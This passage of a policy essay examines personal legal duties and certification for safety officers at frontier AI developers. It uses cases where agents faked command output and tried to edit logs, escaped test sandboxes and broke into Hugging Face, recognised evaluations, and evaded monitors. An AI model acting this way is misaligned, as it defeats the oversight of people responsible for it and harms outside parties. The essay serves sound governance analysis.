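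A better example of liability for the failure itself is the case of Thomas Haider, the chief compliance officer of MoneyGram, a money transfer company. The US Treasury accused him of failing to cut off outlets that his own staff had linked to fraud. It sought $1 million, and in 2017 he settled for $250,000 and a three-year ban from compliance work at money transmitters. The Treasury's case depended on whether he had the authority to cut off the outlets. That is the right question to ask, though formal authority can be of little use if the sales department fights every attempt to exercise it.

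A law can reduce this risk by placing liability for an unsafe release on whoever controls the budget and the release date. In the Thursday case, the accountable executive would be liable for going ahead with an outdated test, and the safety officer would be liable only for hiding the problem or failing to check for it. But a safety officer with less at stake may check less carefully. The executive may also avoid putting decisions in writing, or delegate them as Microsoft's 2025 framework allowed, so courts would have to examine who could actually have stopped the release.

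Officers also need protection from dismissal, but legal protection can be weak. Sarbanes-Oxley lets employees of listed companies challenge retaliation for reporting fraud. The legal scholar Richard Moberly found that only 3.6% of those who did so in the act's first three years won at the first stage. Some of the complaints surely lacked merit, but an officer who knew that figure would not feel very safe. Stronger protection, however, may leave a company stuck with an officer who is incompetent or objects to everything.

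Guaranteed severance may be a better compromise. The company could still remove the officer, but would owe, say, two years' pay to anyone who left within six months of sending the board a written safety objection. Some officers would invent an objection before leaving, so the payment should also depend on giving the regulator a copy, with criminal penalties for knowingly making a false objection.

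## Would these duties work at a frontier AI company?

A duty that works for bank managers or drug makers could still fail at an AI developer. A duty will change what an officer does only if it is specific enough to breach, someone can detect a breach, the threat of a sanction matters to the officer before a catastrophe happens, and the officer has the power and time to act.

### Is the duty definite enough to breach?

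Some parts of compliance with a safety framework are matters of fact, such as whether the company tested the version it is releasing. But the most important decisions, about whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, depend on judgment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model from September, concludes that the model could help someone with basic training make a known biological or chemical weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a new one. The company holds this view "with some uncertainty". A prosecutor would struggle to prove that an officer who signed such a judgment was wrong, let alone dishonest.

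The developer also sets the thresholds. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) records new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. When Mythos 5.2 came out in November, the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) disputed the company's judgment about the research threshold in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. METR, an outside evaluator, had estimated that AI was speeding up work at Anthropic by about 1.9 times. Whether that is too much depends on a threshold that Anthropic set and can change.

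A regulator could remedy this by writing minimum standards. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes this and would never let the required level of safety fall. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, warns that premature rules can entrench policies that don't work.

For example, a rule that developers must monitor their models' written reasoning would have looked sensible a year ago, because models could do little hard thinking without writing it down. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, has since found that, without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The figure for earlier models was about six minutes, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. An officer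 could still truthfully certify compliance with such a rule after it had lost much of its value.

### Can anyone detect a breach?

At present, outsiders mostly learn what the companies choose to tell them. In May 2026 METR documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder, but METR relied on information that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had agreed to share. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, three outside researchers had six days to study what the agents did. Platformer points out that OpenAI was not required to publish so much detail.

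Under the terms of that investigation, the researchers also could not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well the company investigated (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). A case against an officer would depend on those questions.

AI models can also corrupt the evidence. In more than 7% of about 1,300 transcripts, agents faked the output of a command. The fakes were easy to notice. Some agents also tried to alter the original logs, but the researchers did not see any succeed. An officer who certifies compliance based on logs should therefore check that the models under test can't edit them.

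A model used to monitor another can miss many violations. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of an older OpenAI model's violations when it was given only the record of actions, and 51% when it was also given the older model's reasoning. OpenAI has not explained the difference.

Detection is easier because there are few developers. ARI wants a permanent government team to examine each developer's safety practices, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest banks. Covering thousands of firms this way would be very expensive, but covering a handful would not.

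### Can the sanction bite before a catastrophe?

British regulators took five years to fine TSB's chief information officer. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 about ten weeks after Mythos 5.1, and at that pace a developer would release about 26 models in five years. A late penalty can still deter an officer who expects it, but AI executives have no past cases on which to base that expectation.

Fines deter very wealthy executives even less. Suppose a founder owns $5 billion of a developer's shares, and an early release would raise their value by 1%. The founder would gain $50 million, so a $20 million fine would not deter them even if it were certain. An industry ban should work better, because so few companies build frontier models that a banned executive would have almost nowhere else to do similar work. The ban would have to cover voting control as well as employment, or the founder could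 keep running the company through a successor.

Penalties work better when they are triggered by skipped steps and near misses than by a catastrophe. Executives may think a catastrophe is too unlikely to worry about, and those who expect that one would kill them already have a stronger reason to be careful than the penalty.

The fastest sanction is an officer's refusal to sign, because it doesn't require a court. If a model cannot lawfully go on sale without that signature, as with a batch of medicine in the EU, the refusal immediately blocks the founder's release.

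### Does the officer have the power and time to act?

AI agents now do much of the research and coding at these companies, and they work faster than any executive can follow. In July, according to OpenAI's technical report, its agents took less than 13 hours to go from running code on one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator-level access across several parts. An officer who read a summary every morning could have heard nothing about this until it was over.

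Whoever is on duty must therefore have the authority to stop an activity, and stopping must be the default. OpenAI has since adopted a rule like this. If staff receive a severe alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. An officer can't judge every alert, but could reasonably certify that the rule exists and that staff followed it.

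Release decisions allow more time, though not much. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that rapid development and the rising cost of computing are putting pressure on the researchers who evaluate frontier models. In the Thursday case, an officer who gets the results on Tuesday has real power only if they can postpone the release.

### Certifying a model that suspects a test

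Suppose an officer has to certify Mythos 5.2. Anthropic rated the model's risk of unsafe behavior in high-stakes situations as low. In more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened test environment, it used passwords or files from outside that environment in 3.1% of cases, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

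But in 96% of runs in one of AISI's tests, a pre-release version considered whether it was being evaluated, ifeng reports. The officer can't tell from the test results alone whether the model is much safer than its predecessor or better at recognising tests and behaving well in them.

The officer has much less evidence after excluding runs in which the model mentions that it might be in a test. If a model behaves well in all 1,000 runs of a test, the officer could be 95% confident that its true rate of bad behavior under those conditions is below about 0.3%. If the model mentioned a possible test in 960 of those runs and the officer counts only the other 40, the upper limit rises to about 7%. Even those 40 runs may not be representative, since a model can detect signs of a test without mentioning them.

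Suspecting a test does not always make a model look better. An OpenAI study in November tested whether six of the company's models respected warnings and compared the results with similar cases from real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The results depended on what a model thought the test was for. Models respected the warnings 61% of the time when they guessed the purpose correctly, but only 23% when they thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions.

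The study covered only six models and one kind of behavior, and it only roughly matched tests to real cases. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the test was useful for comparing models even though its estimates of how often each would misbehave were inaccurate.

Nobody has published a comparable estimate for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic reported that awareness of being tested shaped a real choice in 43% of the model's automated audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company says almost nothing about whether this awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much.

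An honest officer could sign something like this:

"We ran every test our framework requires on the version we are releasing, and the results were within the framework's limits. In one outside test, the model considered whether it was being tested in 96% of runs. We do not know how much this affected our results."

Everything in the statement can be checked, and leaving out the second sentence would be misleading. A regulator could make the statement more useful by requiring a comparison with the model's behavior in real use and separate results for runs in which the model showed no suspicion that it was being tested. The officer would then have a personal reason to commission the study that Cheema wants.

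The rule should also stop officers from discounting bad results because the model seemed to think the situation was artificial. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied an AISI test in which Mythos 5 attacked real people who had nothing to do with its task. In replications, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. OpenAI's study suggests that some test failures do exaggerate the danger, but the officer should have to disclose the failure and argue openly that it does so.

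If tests can't settle how a model will behave, the officer might rely on catching bad behavior in use, but that is getting harder too. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. In the weakest of AISI's simulated environments, 45% of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. These figures are not estimates for the product that customers use, because AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, against a monitor that saw only its actions.

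A risk rating such as "low" would be the worst thing to make an officer certify. In September, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk that a misbehaving model would cause a catastrophe from "very low" to "low", because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. An officer who had certified "very low" in the spring might have been honest and careful, and a law that punished them for the change would discourage companies from admitting that new evidence had changed their assessment.

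### What an officer might have signed before the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. The tests were supposed to run in isolated environments, but agents could fetch software through an internal service called Artifactory. Some of the tasks were probably impossible, and the agents went looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI's report gives these dates:

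- **26 May:** by this date, agents have reached the internet through Artifactory. An internal team sees forbidden internet access at around the same time.
- **27 June:** a security tool raises an alert. Responders connect it to agents that are using Artifactory to exchange messages and move through the network. On-call staff advise that the test run need not stop.
- **5 July:** responders discover that agents have gained administrator control of Artifactory. They take it offline and rebuild it.
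- **7 July:** the cybersecurity tests resume.
- **8 July:** agents reach the internet again.
- **11–13 July:** agents break into Hugging Face's systems.
- **20 July:** after a new alert the day before, OpenAI finds evidence connecting its agents to the break-in, which Hugging Face had announced on 16 July.

No officer had to certify anything, but suppose one had needed to sign a statement on 7 July before the tests could resume. The table gives four possible wordings for that statement.

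| Statement | Was it false? | What could a prosecutor show? |
|---|---|---|
| "Agents in our tests cannot reach the internet." | Yes, as the next day proved | Perhaps carelessness, given what happened in May, but the agents used a new flaw |
| "No agent has reached the internet without permission this year." | Yes | Carelessness, if the officer never asked the team that saw it happen |
| "After every security alert, we stopped the test until we understood the cause." | Yes | Carelessness at least, because the responders had advised against stopping |
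| "We have blocked the routes that we know agents used to take over Artifactory." | Probably not | Nothing |

The third statement, a process certificate, is the most useful because an officer who asked the on-call staff would have learned the truth in time. An officer could have signed the fourth statement the day before the agents escaped again, and it would have been true.

Proving that the officer knew any of this would have been much harder. OpenAI reports that the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the agents' message board at the time, although responders had identified it on 27 June. The leaders might have learned of it through sub-certification if responders had had to answer the question, "Has any agent used a service in a way we did not intend?" But staff who thought the run was harmless in June might have reassured the officer in July.

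The timing of a certificate matters as much as its wording. A quarterly certificate on the Facebook order's schedule would have been due on 14 August, a month after the break-in. A certificate tied to release would not have covered the main model, because OpenAI never intended to release it. The duty could have helped in this case only if it had applied to internal use and to restarting a test after a serious alert.

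The company would also have needed to decide who could stop the run. OpenAI now plans to "clarify decision rights" for incidents like this, including who can pause activity and who approves restarting it. Until a company assigns those rights, almost everyone involved can argue that the decision was someone else's to make.

### The case for personal duties

The July incident is also the best argument for a named officer. OpenAI had received an alert, its staff understood much of it, and the company had 11 days to act before the agents reached the internet again. But no senior person had a personal duty to find out what the responders knew. Creating that duty would add very little burden, and it could apply to a near miss in which nobody died and the company lost little.

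Supporters of Jayapal's charter plan add that dangerous industries have long accepted public conditions. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, said that banks, drug makers and nuclear operators must meet such conditions before doing business, "and AI companies should be no different", according to Broadband Breakfast.

Khan made the comparison to defend charters for companies, but it also fits individuals fairly well. British regulators approve senior bankers, a Qualified Person certifies each batch of medicine in the EU, and the US licenses the people who operate nuclear reactors. A regulator can take away an approval or a licence without a criminal trial, which partly solves the problem of slow courts.

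The comparison is weaker on standards, because bankers, Qualified Persons and reactor operators all work to rules that a public authority wrote or approved. Requiring only a signature would copy the easiest part of those systems, so the comparison also supports public standards. Jayapal's plan does include federal approval of high-risk systems.

### Auditors, strict liability and evaluators inside the company

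Critics of personal duties can point to three alternatives that don't depend on one executive's honesty.

Independent audit is the closest substitute for personal certification. An officer's certificate can help show that a developer follows its framework, but not that the framework is good enough. ARI would reserve the judgment about adequacy for the government. It would also have government examiners do all the checking at first, because it thinks there is not yet a healthy market of independent verifiers.

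Auditors still depend on what the company gives them. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for developers, describes early access to those models as voluntary. Jones (2026) reports that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the first time it had bypassed the institute. According to Exame, OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI models to process the full reasoning of OpenAI's models, and AISI found that this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

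An audit therefore provides evidence that a certifying officer needs, and the officer can confirm that the auditor received the final version of the model and every record they requested. ARI evidently considers the two compatible, since its plan also requires each developer to name an officer responsible for the framework.

Under strict company liability, victims wouldn't have to prove negligence. Future of Life Institute, which proposes this in a model bill, argues that they can't prove it when only the developer has access to the evidence about design, training and safety choices. Strict liability would also give the company a reason to guard against dangers that no rule or certificate mentions. Personal duties are weakest against those dangers, so strict liability helps most there.

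But strict liability would have done nothing about the July incident, which came nowhere near the bill's threshold for catastrophic harm. It is also limited, as Shavell pointed out, because a company can't pay for more harm than it can afford. Strict liability doesn't replace certification or produce evidence to support it before a disaster. The two could work well together, because a company that must pay regardless of fault has less reason to keep its officers ignorant.

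Evaluators inside the company come closest to making some signatures unnecessary, because they can run the tests themselves. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has announced it will allow at least some form of this. An evaluator with access to live alerts could have read the 27 June alert the same day, and would have had less reason than an employee to want the run to finish. However, OpenAI's own responders read the alert and let the run continue, and an evaluator might have done the same. An evaluator who objected could not have stopped the run without the authority to do so.

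Evaluators would also make the remaining signatures more credible. If an on-site evaluator raised the chance of exposing a false certificate from 3% to 30%, that would deter lying as much as raising the penalty from $20 million to $200 million, which few safety officers could pay.

An evaluator can't establish alone whether the company has shown them everything. They could easily miss an unreleased model or a separate group of test machines. An officer could sign a complete list of such models and machines, and the evaluator could report anything missing from it.
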